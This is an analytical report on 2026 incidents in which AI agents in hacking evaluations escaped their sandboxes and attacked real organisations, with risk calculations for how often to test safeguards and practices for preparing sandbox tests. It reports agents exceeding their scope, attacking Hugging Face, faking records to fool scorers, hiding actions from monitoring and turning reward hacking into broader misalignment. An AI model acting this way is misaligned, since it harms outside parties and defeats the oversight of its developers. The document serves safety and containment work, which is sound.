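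Anthropic's researchers edited the incident transcripts at a chosen point and let the model continue from there. In the original version, Opus 4.7 went on to act against the real company about 69% of the time. When the researchers added a notice to the company's system saying that access was not permitted, this fell to about 23%, mostly harmless browsing or reading. A firm message from the operator stopped these actions entirely.

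The researchers reminded Mythos 5 during the task that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so one clear paragraph about scope at the start may not be enough.

A prompt that makes the agent more cautious might also lower its score. Evaluators could allow the agent to attack its assigned target as hard as it can and firmly instruct it to leave everything else alone, but OpenAI's comparison does not show whether this would give the same measurement of ability as the lighter prompts.

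### Operational failure or misaligned models

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told they had no internet access and instructed to find a flag, so they reasonably mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it realised its target was real.

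Six weeks later, Anthropic took much of this back. It still regards the configuration error as the immediate cause and believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But it now also blames the models for recklessness and for biased reasoning, in which they read the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements.

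The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1%. The researchers then reran the incident from just before the model committed to publishing its package, with more obvious signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, about as often as before. Stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing by that route, though in 22% of those reruns it then looked for a simulated way to publish.

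The research model may have backed off by luck the first time. When Anthropic reran it from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

These experiments have weaknesses. In the longer reruns, another model simulated the computer's responses. AI graders classified most of the results, and each rerun began with a transcript already full of the model's earlier conduct. Even so, the September interpretation deserves more weight than the July one because Anthropic based it on much more work and it reflects worse on the company. Anthropic also admits that it dropped some alignment exercises from Mythos 5's training, which it now calls a mistake.

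The METR and Redwood findings on OpenAI's agents are even harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The agents were told that only the specified weakness would count. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined the attack because they thought it would help the other agents. At least one declined and called the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* posted on the forum LessWrong. Wijk and colleagues also found that at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained faked records of what an agent had done. These were small trials of a technique meant to fool the automatic scorer.

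The investigators acknowledge several limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not check OpenAI's own account, and their remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. Because there was so much text, they had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The only evidence about the training is OpenAI's own review, which found that out-of-bounds probing had increased over one of the research model's training runs and had sometimes earned it reward.

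Comparing different models in the same conditions is one way to separate the two kinds of cause. AISI gave several models the same challenges and the same internet access, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. This suggests the model matters, although it would be weaker evidence if Mythos 5 also had most of the runs. Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds, and tested eight of its models on it. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves, which don't carry over to real systems because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and any model that took the exercise for a simulation was correct.

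The argument over whether these were operational or alignment failures is partly about which of two conditions to blame, since the damage required both a sandbox that failed to contain the agent and an agent that misused its access. How much each contributed varies considerably between the incidents. In January the model tried eight times to give up, and most of the blame belongs to the broken command and the open connection. At OpenAI, the models' behaviour explains much more, because agents broke through a real barrier to get something they recognised as off limits.

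### Capability evaluations as tests of containment

Nobody in these six cases was trying to test a sandbox or an off switch, so one could fairly object that the cases show the dangers of measuring hacking ability but are little evidence about tests of shutdown or containment.

The objection is largely right about AISI's tests, because there was no network barrier to test. It is weaker for OpenAI's, where the sandbox had to contain thousands of agents skilled at breaking into computers. This was a very demanding test of the sandbox, but OpenAI ran it without the preparations that testers make when they expect an escape. A deliberate test of whether a sandbox can contain a capable model would also require lowering the model's refusals and giving it a reason to escape, so it would carry many of the same risks.

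Simple proof tests, such as revoking an idle agent's login to see whether it loses access, have little in common with any of these incidents. The January run shows the harm that skipping such a test can cause. The command for ending the task was a kind of shutdown mechanism, and it had a hidden fault that appeared only when the command was needed. Trying the command once on a harmless task beforehand would probably have revealed the fault.

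### Whether the dangers would have appeared anyway

The other objection is that the tests only revealed problems that already existed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the METR and Redwood investigators, writing in a personal capacity, calls the attack "a major warning shot". On this view, it was better to find out in July 2026 what agents could do than to find out later from more capable ones.

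There is good evidence for this as far as the models' tendencies go. Agents at OpenAI had already reached the internet and used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, during training, when nobody was evaluating them. Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of a simulated sandbox in about 60% of runs on ordinary programming and data work, so the problem isn't confined to hacking exercises. Anthropic also says that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

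Testing almost certainly caused the attack on Hugging Face. The attack required a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, thousands of simultaneous agents, impossible tasks, days of running time and missing safeguards, a combination very unlikely to occur in ordinary use. Anthropic likewise thinks its models would be unlikely to behave as they did in ordinary use, where nobody is telling them to carry out a cyberattack, and says that the classifiers on its released models would have blocked the three main incidents. Both companies have an interest in attributing the incidents to test conditions, but a classifier that blocks hacking would very probably have blocked most of what happened.

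A simulation could perhaps have given this warning without a real attack. Anthropic has since built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack with no real targets. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a variant deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. A simulation can therefore expose the tendency without harming anyone, at least in a model that has it strongly. But Anthropic based this one on the record of a real attack, and before July it had never tried a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and also had no permitted solution.

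## Deciding whether and how often to test

Testing a safeguard more often leaves hidden faults less time to do harm, but each test could itself cause an accident. Engineers in the nuclear and process industries use a short calculation to balance these risks. The result is much rougher for an AI system because some of the inputs are little better than guesses, but the calculation still shows which guesses most affect the result.

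### The best interval between tests

Suppose people test a safeguard at intervals of length T and repair any fault they find. Hidden faults arise at a rate λ, so the chance that one is present grows from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next, and averages λT/2. If demands on the safeguard arrive at a rate f, about fλT/2 of them per unit of time occur while it is broken. If each of these unmet demands causes harm H, the risk from hidden faults is fHλT/2 per unit of time.

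Testing has a risk of its own. If c is the expected harm from one test, a test every T adds c/T per unit of time. The total is

R = fHλT/2 + c/T.

Lengthening the interval slightly raises the hidden-fault risk at a rate of fHλ/2 and lowers the test risk at a rate of c/T². The total is lowest where these changes cancel out, so that fHλ/2 = c/T², which gives

T* = √(2c/(fHλ)).

At this interval, the risk from hidden faults equals the risk from testing. The interval grows with the square root of the test's danger, so it only doubles when a test is four times as dangerous.

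The figure for c should include any accident the test might cause and the harm expected while the safeguard is off. If the safeguard is off for a time τ, demands still arrive at the rate f, so the expected harm is fHτ unless a compensating measure is in place.

Testing less often does not, however, reduce the expected harm from failed restoration. If testers leave the safeguard disabled after a share r of tests, and nobody notices until the next test, the expected harm is rfHT per test, or rfH per unit of time regardless of the interval T.

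Here is an invented example, with time in months. An off switch develops a hidden fault about once in 50 months (λ = 0.02), and somebody needs the switch about once in ten months (f = 0.1). Harm is measured in unmet demands, so H = 1. Each test disables the switch for a day and a half, or 0.05 months, and does no other harm, so c = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The best interval between tests is then √5, or about 2.2 months.

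| Test interval | Monthly risk from hidden faults | Monthly risk from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.0010 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 |
| 2.2 months | 0.0022 | 0.0023 | 0.0045 |
| 6 months | 0.0060 | 0.0008 | 0.0068 |
| 12 months | 0.0120 | 0.0004 | 0.0124 |

Testing at the best interval leaves a risk equal to one unmet demand in about 19 years, compared with 14 years for monthly tests and a little under seven for yearly tests. If nobody ever tests the switch, a fault is discovered only when the switch is needed and fails. A fault takes 50 months on average to arise, and the next demand comes an average of ten months later, so the risk is one unmet demand in 60 months, or about 0.017 a month.

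Now suppose the test also has a 3.6% chance of causing an accident as bad as an unmet demand. That is close to the Hawaiian warning centre's record of one bad drill in 27. This raises c to 0.041 and T* to about 6.4 months. Even with tests at that interval, the risk is 0.013 a month, not far below the risk of never testing. With a test this dangerous, the testers would gain more by making it safer than by adjusting its timing.

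Moderate errors in the inputs are tolerable. An estimate of c that is four times too high puts the interval off by a factor of two, and testing at twice or half the best interval raises the risk by only 25%. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the interval is wrong by a factor of ten and the risk is about five times the minimum.

### How the formula compares with nuclear practice

Kim and colleagues derived the same two terms for nuclear plants. They replace fH with the increase in core damage frequency while a component is broken, which they take from a risk model of the plant. Their c is the chance that a test causes a reactor trip, multiplied by the chance that the trip leads to core damage.

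As an example, Kim and colleagues used the valves that shut off the main steam line in boiling water reactors, with operating records for 30 reactors in 1985. With a test every three months, the risk from hidden faults was 5.18 × 10⁻⁷ a year and the risk from trips caused by testing was 1.81 × 10⁻⁷. The two risks would be equal at an interval of 54 days, which they treat as the shortest worthwhile interval. By the formula above, this interval also has the lowest total risk. Operators at one plant, Quad Cities 2, were testing every two weeks, which on these figures carries about twice the total risk of testing every 54 days.

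Kim and colleagues judge a test by the ratio of the risk it detects to the risk it causes. This ratio can be misleading because it keeps improving as the interval between tests gets longer and more faults build up for each test to find. For the steam valves, lengthening the interval from 91 to 150 days raises the ratio from 2.9 to 7.8, but it also raises the total risk by 38%. Kim and colleagues call that increase marginal and think operators could accept it.

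It is perhaps small compared with the uncertainty in the data, which included only three trips caused by valve tests. Kim and colleagues estimated a 6.7% chance of a trip per test, partly from the plant model's figure for how often such trips happen. A direct count gives 2.5%, or three trips in 120 tests, assuming four tests a year at each reactor. With that estimate, the best interval between tests falls from 54 days to about 33.

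They also warn against making an interval more than about twice as long, because staff who seldom run a test lose practice and make more mistakes. The same could easily happen to people who shut down an AI system once a year. Choi and Jiang made a related calculation for the shutdown system of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, weighing spurious trips against the chance that the system is unavailable.

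IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems, uses roughly λT/2 as the average chance that a simple safeguard fails when needed. For the invented off switch, tested every 2.2 months, this is 0.022. That falls in the lowest of the standard's four safety bands, which runs from one failure in ten demands to one in a hundred. The standard reserves this measure for safeguards that face no more than one demand a year, and the example is slightly above that limit, at 1.2. The formula also leaves out accidents caused by testing, so a designer who considered only λT/2 could always improve the result by testing more often.

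### Repeated runs and clean records

An evaluation of an AI model may consist of thousands of runs, so even a tiny risk per run adds up. Anthropic's first search found six runs with attacks on real organisations among 141,006, or about 4.3 in 100,000. If the runs were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in a batch of 10,000 would be

1 − (1 − 0.000043)^10,000 ≈ 35%.

But the runs were not independent. Four of the six hit the same company, and all six depended on an internet connection that should have been closed. Suppose that 5% of batches have an open connection and that every attack happens in one of those. The average rate per run stays the same, but the chance that a batch contains any attack drops to about 5%. A batch with any attacks has eight or nine on average. A planner who treated the runs as independent would expect attacks in too many batches and be unprepared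 for so many at once.

A clean record only puts an upper limit on the risk per run, q, which can be calculated with the same formula as for the Hawaiian drills. The limit is the value of q at which n clean runs in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a q of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 10,000 clean runs, a tester can be 95% confident that the risk is below 3 in 10,000 per run. If the risk were at that limit, the next 10,000 runs would still cause three incidents on average.

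The n in this rule must be the number of independent chances for the fault to appear. Ten thousand runs in a single sandbox are good evidence about that sandbox but very weak evidence about another. If the runs used ten separately built sandboxes, and the worry is that someone connected one of them wrongly, then n is 10 and the upper limit is about 26% per sandbox.

Someone also has to notice the incidents. After its first search missed the January run, Anthropic filtered 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. This search found all four incidents, which is mildly reassuring. But staff already knew about those four, and a search that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

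### Where the formula breaks down for AI

The formula depends on a steady fault rate, but an AI system can change abruptly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, built new evaluations from the failures, and later restored limited access. The old results had become less informative because the model was of a new kind, not because anything had worn out.

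Testers can partly deal with this by running tests right after changes to the system. Suppose developers alter the system once a month and each change has a 2% chance of breaking the off switch, so λ is still 0.02. Testing every two months would leave a risk of 0.0045 a month if faults could arise at any time. Testing right after every second change finds half the faults immediately, which lowers the risk to 0.0035 with no extra tests.

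A more serious problem is that demands may depend on faults, since an agent may try to leave a sandbox because it has found a gap. If a gap raises the demand rate in the example from 0.1 to 1 a month, the best interval between tests shrinks from 2.2 months to about three weeks.

The figure of 0.1 may also be unrealistic for a sandbox in a leading AI laboratory. OpenAI's agents got past network controls or took over a server in May, June and July 2026. OpenAI says that on 20 September a model in training used a network misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. These were only the successful attempts, so the rate of demands was presumably higher.

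Testing may also change the rates if an agent learns from being stopped. λ and c would then depend on how many tests have already been run, and no single interval would be best.

Finally, nobody agrees on how bad the worst harm from an AI system could be. This matters less for the timing of tests than one might expect. If a test accident and an unmet demand would do equal harm, then c is proportional to H. Writing q for the chance of an accident in a test gives

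T* = √(2(q + fτ)/(fλ)),

and H has dropped out. It remains in the total risk, however, so the formula can't settle whether anyone should be running the system in the first place.

H also remains in the formula when the two harms differ. Testing an off switch on an idle agent might at worst waste an afternoon, while a broken off switch might at worst cause a disaster, which is a strong reason to test often. With a capability evaluation, the test may be the more harmful of the two, since a model running without its usual safeguards could do more damage than it would in ordinary use.

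### Deciding without reliable numbers

Testers who cannot estimate c can instead calculate the value that would make a given interval T the best one, which is fHλT²/2. With the invented rates, monthly testing is best if each test does about a thousandth as much expected harm as an unmet demand, and daily testing is best if each test does about a millionth. The testers can then ask whether they believe a test is that safe, and whether the answer still holds if f or λ is ten times higher. If the same choice is best across the whole plausible range, they don't need a better estimate.

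Clean runs alone will rarely support a risk estimate as low as one in a million per run, because that would take about three million independent runs. The argument for very frequent testing therefore has to rest on something else, usually isolation from the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has teams of its strongest models continuously try to escape its research sandboxes. It has also put network barriers around the whole cluster to isolate it from the internet. Continuous testing makes sense only if those outer barriers hold when a model escapes its sandbox.

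Hazard analysis looks for dangers without assigning probabilities. One well-known method is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe. A command might be missing, have no effect, do harm in some states of the system, come too early or too late, or end too soon.

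A command to stop a test can go wrong in several ways. It can fail, as it did when the early Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end its own run. It can cause harm, as the shutdown at Chernobyl did. Staff may not give it, as when OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert in June. An operator might also stop an agent but forget the other processes it had started. An analyst could have listed all of these possibilities beforehand without knowing how likely any of them was.

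The diagram can also help. For Anthropic's evaluations, it would have had to show who was responsible for closing the internet connection and who checked it, and drawing this might have exposed the misunderstanding. But analysts can examine only what they think to draw, and few people would have drawn OpenAI's package server as a place where agents leave one another messages.

A safety case combines the analysis and evidence into an argument that others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. AISI's definition also covers training, and the idea can easily be extended to a test. For example, the testers might claim that no agent can reach an outside system, and give as evidence that they checked every connection from inside the sandbox that morning.

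OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

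卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague from outside the team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in the argument, and the team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If somebody later finds a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must start a prepared plan to pause every affected run.

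The pause rule is especially useful for tests, because it ends approval for a test when the evidence behind that approval no longer holds. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover internal or public deployment. OpenAI also recommends in the guidelines that models taken from training runs be used to attack its own sandboxes, "subject to a safety analysis", so it accepts that a containment test needs its own safety argument.

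There are good reasons not to expect too much of safety cases. The debate about their foundations, to which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* contributes, is still young. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a forum post, warns that asking people to build an argument for safety may encourage motivated reasoning. The post quotes Joshua Clymer, who thinks the main benefit will be clearer thinking among researchers. He also raises the problem of failures too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. A well-written argument doesn't lower the 3/n limit. The dissenting report sensibly addresses the worry about motivated reasoning, though its author works for the same company.

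### Testing in full, in part, in simulation, later or not at all

A full test uses a capable model, realistic conditions and, where the question requires it, lowered safeguards. It can find faults that any milder test would miss. In TAG24's *OpenAI model goes rogue during test*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology defends testing with lower guardrails because people need to know in advance what models will be able to do. He also thinks testers should treat test environments like biocontainment laboratories. A full test is easiest to justify when a hidden fault would be very damaging, simpler methods have found what they can, and the testers know they can stop safely.

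Methods that take fewer resources can still find many faults. In a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal code and documents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. If two people can find faults like these in three weeks, hidden faults are probably common enough to make regular checking worthwhile.

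Partial tests are most valuable when combined with rare full ones. For the off switch whose full test has c = 0.041, a quick monthly check might find 80% of faults at an expected harm of 0.0005. The risk from the quick check would then be about 0.0013 a month, counting both its own harm and the faults it will find but has not found yet. The remaining 20% of faults would still need the full test, but its best interval would grow to about 14 months, with a risk of 0.0057 a month. The total would be 0.007 a month, a little over half the 0.013 for full tests alone.

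OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 and used smaller training runs and evaluations to check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Partial tests like these miss faults that appear only at full scale. For example, a trial with ten agents would probably not have produced a message board with 1,200 users.

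In a simulation or a replay, c can be close to zero. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through its expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with this attack in mind.

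Anthropic's replay was more informative because it exposed a failure. Anthropic ran its incident transcripts through new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. This test put nobody at risk. Testers should normally learn all they can from simulation before they try anything more dangerous.

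Postponing a test makes sense if the delay will make the test much safer. In the example with c = 0.041, if a test is due at 6.4 months, postponing it by two months adds about fHλ × 6.4 × 2 = 0.026 to the risk from hidden faults. If the testers use those months to reduce c by 0.036, to 0.005, waiting is worth it. The delay adds much less risk if the system is switched off in the meantime, since it then makes no demands on its safeguards. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it kept many training and evaluation jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments.

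It is reasonable to skip a test when it would destroy the safeguard, when it could reveal very little, or when nobody can put a credible limit on the harm it might do. Without the test, people have no good evidence that the safeguard works, so they should avoid depending on it. For example, if a company cannot test its invoice agent's off switch without endangering real payments, it can have the agent draft payments and a clerk send them.

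## Preparing a test of a sandbox

Once testers decide that a sandbox is worth testing, most of the precautions they can take against an accident come before the test starts. The incidents of 2026 suggest six steps in particular, and each has a recognisable sign that people have skipped it.

### Six steps before the first run

The testers should begin by writing down a specific question, such as "If we tell this model to escape, can it reach a machine outside the sandbox within a day?" No test result could answer a question as vague as "Is the sandbox secure?" A specific question also helps the testers see what the test doesn't need, such as a live internet connection. A team has probably skipped this step if its members can't say which result would make them stop using the sandbox.

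Next, the testers list every safeguard that will be off or weaker during the test and write a compensating measure beside each one. If the same measure appears beside every entry, they have not really compensated for anything. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had monitors reading the models' reasoning on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that these monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the attack. A written list would have shown this gap next to the missing classifiers and system prompts, with only the sandbox to compensate for them all. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) likewise reports that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

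Testers then measure the isolation from inside the sandbox, on the day of the test. An engineer tries to reach outside addresses by every kind of connection the machine offers and checks that every attempt fails. The same check is worth running in a sandbox with a deliberate opening, because a broken script would also report only failures. A diagram, a supplier's assurance or a measurement older than the last change to the network is not enough. Measurement won't find every flaw. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before July, and the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

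Somebody also needs the authority to stop the test without asking permission. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the security incident of 5 July did not know about the board. The stop mechanism also needs to be tested. When a model got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the automatic stop failed and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). A team isn't ready if two members name different people as the one in charge, or if nobody has used the stop command on this system.

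The testers should set the abort criteria before anyone has a reason to want the test to continue. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can take many actions in that time. Claude Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions in the run where it published its malicious package, and the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so it averaged between 28 and 94 actions per half hour. In a sandbox test it is better to stop at once and investigate afterwards, since a false alarm only delays the test. Undefined terms such as "serious" or "unusual" behaviour are a sign that the testers haven't really set the criteria.

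Finally, the testers start small, as software engineers do in chaos engineering. In this practice, popularized by Netflix, engineers deliberately break parts of a working service to see whether the rest keeps working. They begin with a small share of the traffic, and the experiment stops automatically if it starts to harm customers. They call the damage an experiment could do its "blast radius". For a sandbox test, the blast radius depends on the number of agents, how long they run, and what their passwords and permissions would let them access if they got out.

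The gain from starting small can be very large. Suppose that each agent has, independently, a chance q = 1% of escaping. Launching 10,000 agents at once leads to 100 escapes on average. If the testers launch 10, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, and go on only after a stage without escapes, the average is

10q + 100q(1 − q)^10 + 1,000q(1 − q)^110 + 10,000q(1 − q)^1,110 ≈ 4.3.

Increasing the number of agents in stages works only if the testers detect an escape before they start the next stage. It also doesn't protect against faults that appear only when many agents run together, such as agents pooling their discoveries, so the larger stages still need their own abort criteria.

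### What Anthropic asked of outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It singled out cyber evaluations because they favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and because testers run them many thousands of times. There was also a case for common rules because developers share suppliers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that Irregular was the testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

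Anthropic wants evaluations to run by default in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection goes to the interface the agent uses to reach the model, and testers keep the keys to that interface outside the sandbox. They verify this setup before every evaluation.

This practice would have stopped all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would also have stopped one that Irregular reported to OpenAI on 29 July, in which OpenAI's models had been told they had no internet access but attacked a real website whose domain happened to match the fictional target's name. Applied strictly, it would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face too, because it rules out the package server through which the agents escaped. Testers would have to copy all the software an agent might need into the sandbox beforehand, which is inconvenient but not a serious obstacle.

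AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Anthropic allows such tests of its unreleased models only after working with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. AISI's staff noticed the trouble on the last of the four days, so its tests probably would not have met this condition.

Testers should search the sandbox for anything that works as a password outside it, not only for keys. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 used credentials it had discovered inside the exercise to reach the real internet by about its thirtieth action.

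Before an evaluation, testers should also have the model probe the sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the written configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic suggests doing this at length, because a fault that a short trial misses may turn up in thousands of runs.

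Mythos 5 got online so quickly that even a short supervised trial would probably have exposed the open connection. OpenAI's agents found a new way out within about a day of the evaluations restarting in July, so a trial of a few days might well have revealed the flaw in the package server, provided the trial included that server. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend attacking every service that a model could touch during training.

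The choice of model also matters. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of a sandbox, whereas a newer one often kept looking for ways to act outside it. A sandbox may therefore never have been seriously tested, even if it has contained the previous model for a year.

The second sandbox can hide the fault that the testers are looking for. If the inner sandbox has an open internet connection and the outer one blocks it, the model will report that it can't reach the internet. When the testers then remove the outer sandbox for the real evaluation, the connection is open. They can avoid this by recording everything that reaches the outer barrier, since any traffic there means that the inner sandbox leaks, even if the model doesn't report a leak.

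Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries as instructions. Anthropic gives the example of writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open, as it did in Anthropic's incidents, whereas the original statement would be false.

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. A clear statement of scope would probably have helped most with Claude Opus 4.7, which had assumed that its real target was permitted. It would have helped less with Mythos 5, because the effect of a reminder faded quickly. In Anthropic's reruns, the share of runs in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 55% when a single turn came between the reminder and the model's next move, so testers would have to repeat the reminder almost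 constantly. A clear statement might not have stopped OpenAI's agents, because many of them already knew that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

The last practice is live monitoring. A monitor that is given the scope of the exercise watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. This could have limited the damage in every incident, since each run went on for hours, but it might not have stopped the first harmful action.

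Verified isolation would have prevented more incidents than any other practice, and it is the easiest for an outsider to check. Anthropic says it follows the practices itself and has resumed external evaluations under them, but its post describes no way of checking that partners do the same. The practices are also mostly controls on the environment. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. What gives an agent a reason to leave the sandbox therefore matters too.

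### Tasks that agents cannot finish or can cheat on

Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents with a broken task tend to look for other ways to complete it. This check would have removed much of the reason for agents to do so at OpenAI, where the message board was mainly about tasks that no model had ever solved. It would have helped less in two of Anthropic's incidents, where the task was possible at first but became impossible when the model lost its target. Testers therefore also need to check that the target is still there while the evaluation runs, and end the run if it isn't.

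The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. In the incident of 20 September, the agent was supposed to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Diario TI reports that the agent's search tool returned nothing useful, and that the agent tried to reach search engines directly and then found a gap in the network controls.

Testers need very hard tasks to find the upper limit of a model's ability, and they can usually ensure that a task is possible by building it around a solution they already know. When no solution is known, as with research problems, they can't always tell a very hard task from an impossible one, but they can let the agent finish honestly by reporting that it is stuck. OpenAI is expanding its use of automatic graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

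A containment test, more than any other test, needs to let the agent report that it could not do the task. If the sandbox is sound, escape is impossible, and the testers have created the same conditions that drove agents to extremes in July. They should accept "I found no way out, and this is what I tried" as a complete answer.

Tasks that an agent can cheat on cause a related problem, because the agent directs its effort at the scoring system. METR (2026) found that agents in the OpenAI evaluation organised several large projects to fool or tamper with the automatic scorer. An agent may also learn to cheat during training and carry the habit into a test. Anthropic believes that flawed training tasks contributed to its own incidents, and it ran an experiment to see how far this effect could go.

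The researchers took a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models and trained it by reinforcement learning on 80 of the company's real training environments, each consisting of a task and a way of scoring it. Every environment had a flaw that a model had exploited for reward in a real training run, or that a quality review had found a model could exploit. The researchers then tested the trained model in a range of evaluations, including scenarios that drew on the AISI and Hugging Face incidents. Another language model generated the computers' responses, so no command reached a real machine.

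The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, both the company's and other people's. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly try to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the same cyber scenarios on a version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved as much.

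The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is the most convincing evidence, because the two differ only in the extra training. A model trained for just as long on 80 sound environments would be an even better comparison, because it would separate the effect of cheating from the effect of more training. The public models are weaker evidence because they differ in many other ways.

The experiment also used only hackable environments, a much higher share than Anthropic found in its own training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, it flagged a little over 10% of them for problems that included reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce a model that attacks outsiders, but it does not measure how much an ordinary share of flawed tasks contributes. Anthropic calls the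 link to its own incidents a hypothesis and says that cheating is not the only cause.

Some support comes from outside the company. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI, followed up an earlier Anthropic study that had found broader misalignment in models that learned to reward hack. Their work was done outside any company's production training, and the "some" in the title is a reason not to expect the full effect everywhere.

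In the experiment, the trained model appeared well behaved in evaluations that had no clear grader to satisfy, so a clean result on a general behaviour test is weak evidence of how the same model will act when it is pursuing a high score. Anyone preparing a sandbox test should ask the developer how much reward hacking it saw in training, and plan for an agent that will try to escape.

### OpenAI's attempts to break its own containment

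After the September escape, OpenAI had its own models look for further holes before it resumed training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes this search as red-teaming, or attacking one's own defences to improve them.

OpenAI had teams of agents, based on its most capable models for cybersecurity, work on isolated copies of its infrastructure. According to Diario TI, it gave them source code and configuration details, along with goals such as reaching an external server or crossing an internal security boundary. Providing the code and configuration made the test harder for the sandbox than most real escapes would be, because an agent in an ordinary evaluation has to discover the layout for itself. The infrastructure had several layers of protection, including restricted containers, virtual machines (simulated computers that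 separate a program from the real machine), traffic filters and systems meant to halt a run when they detect dangerous activity.

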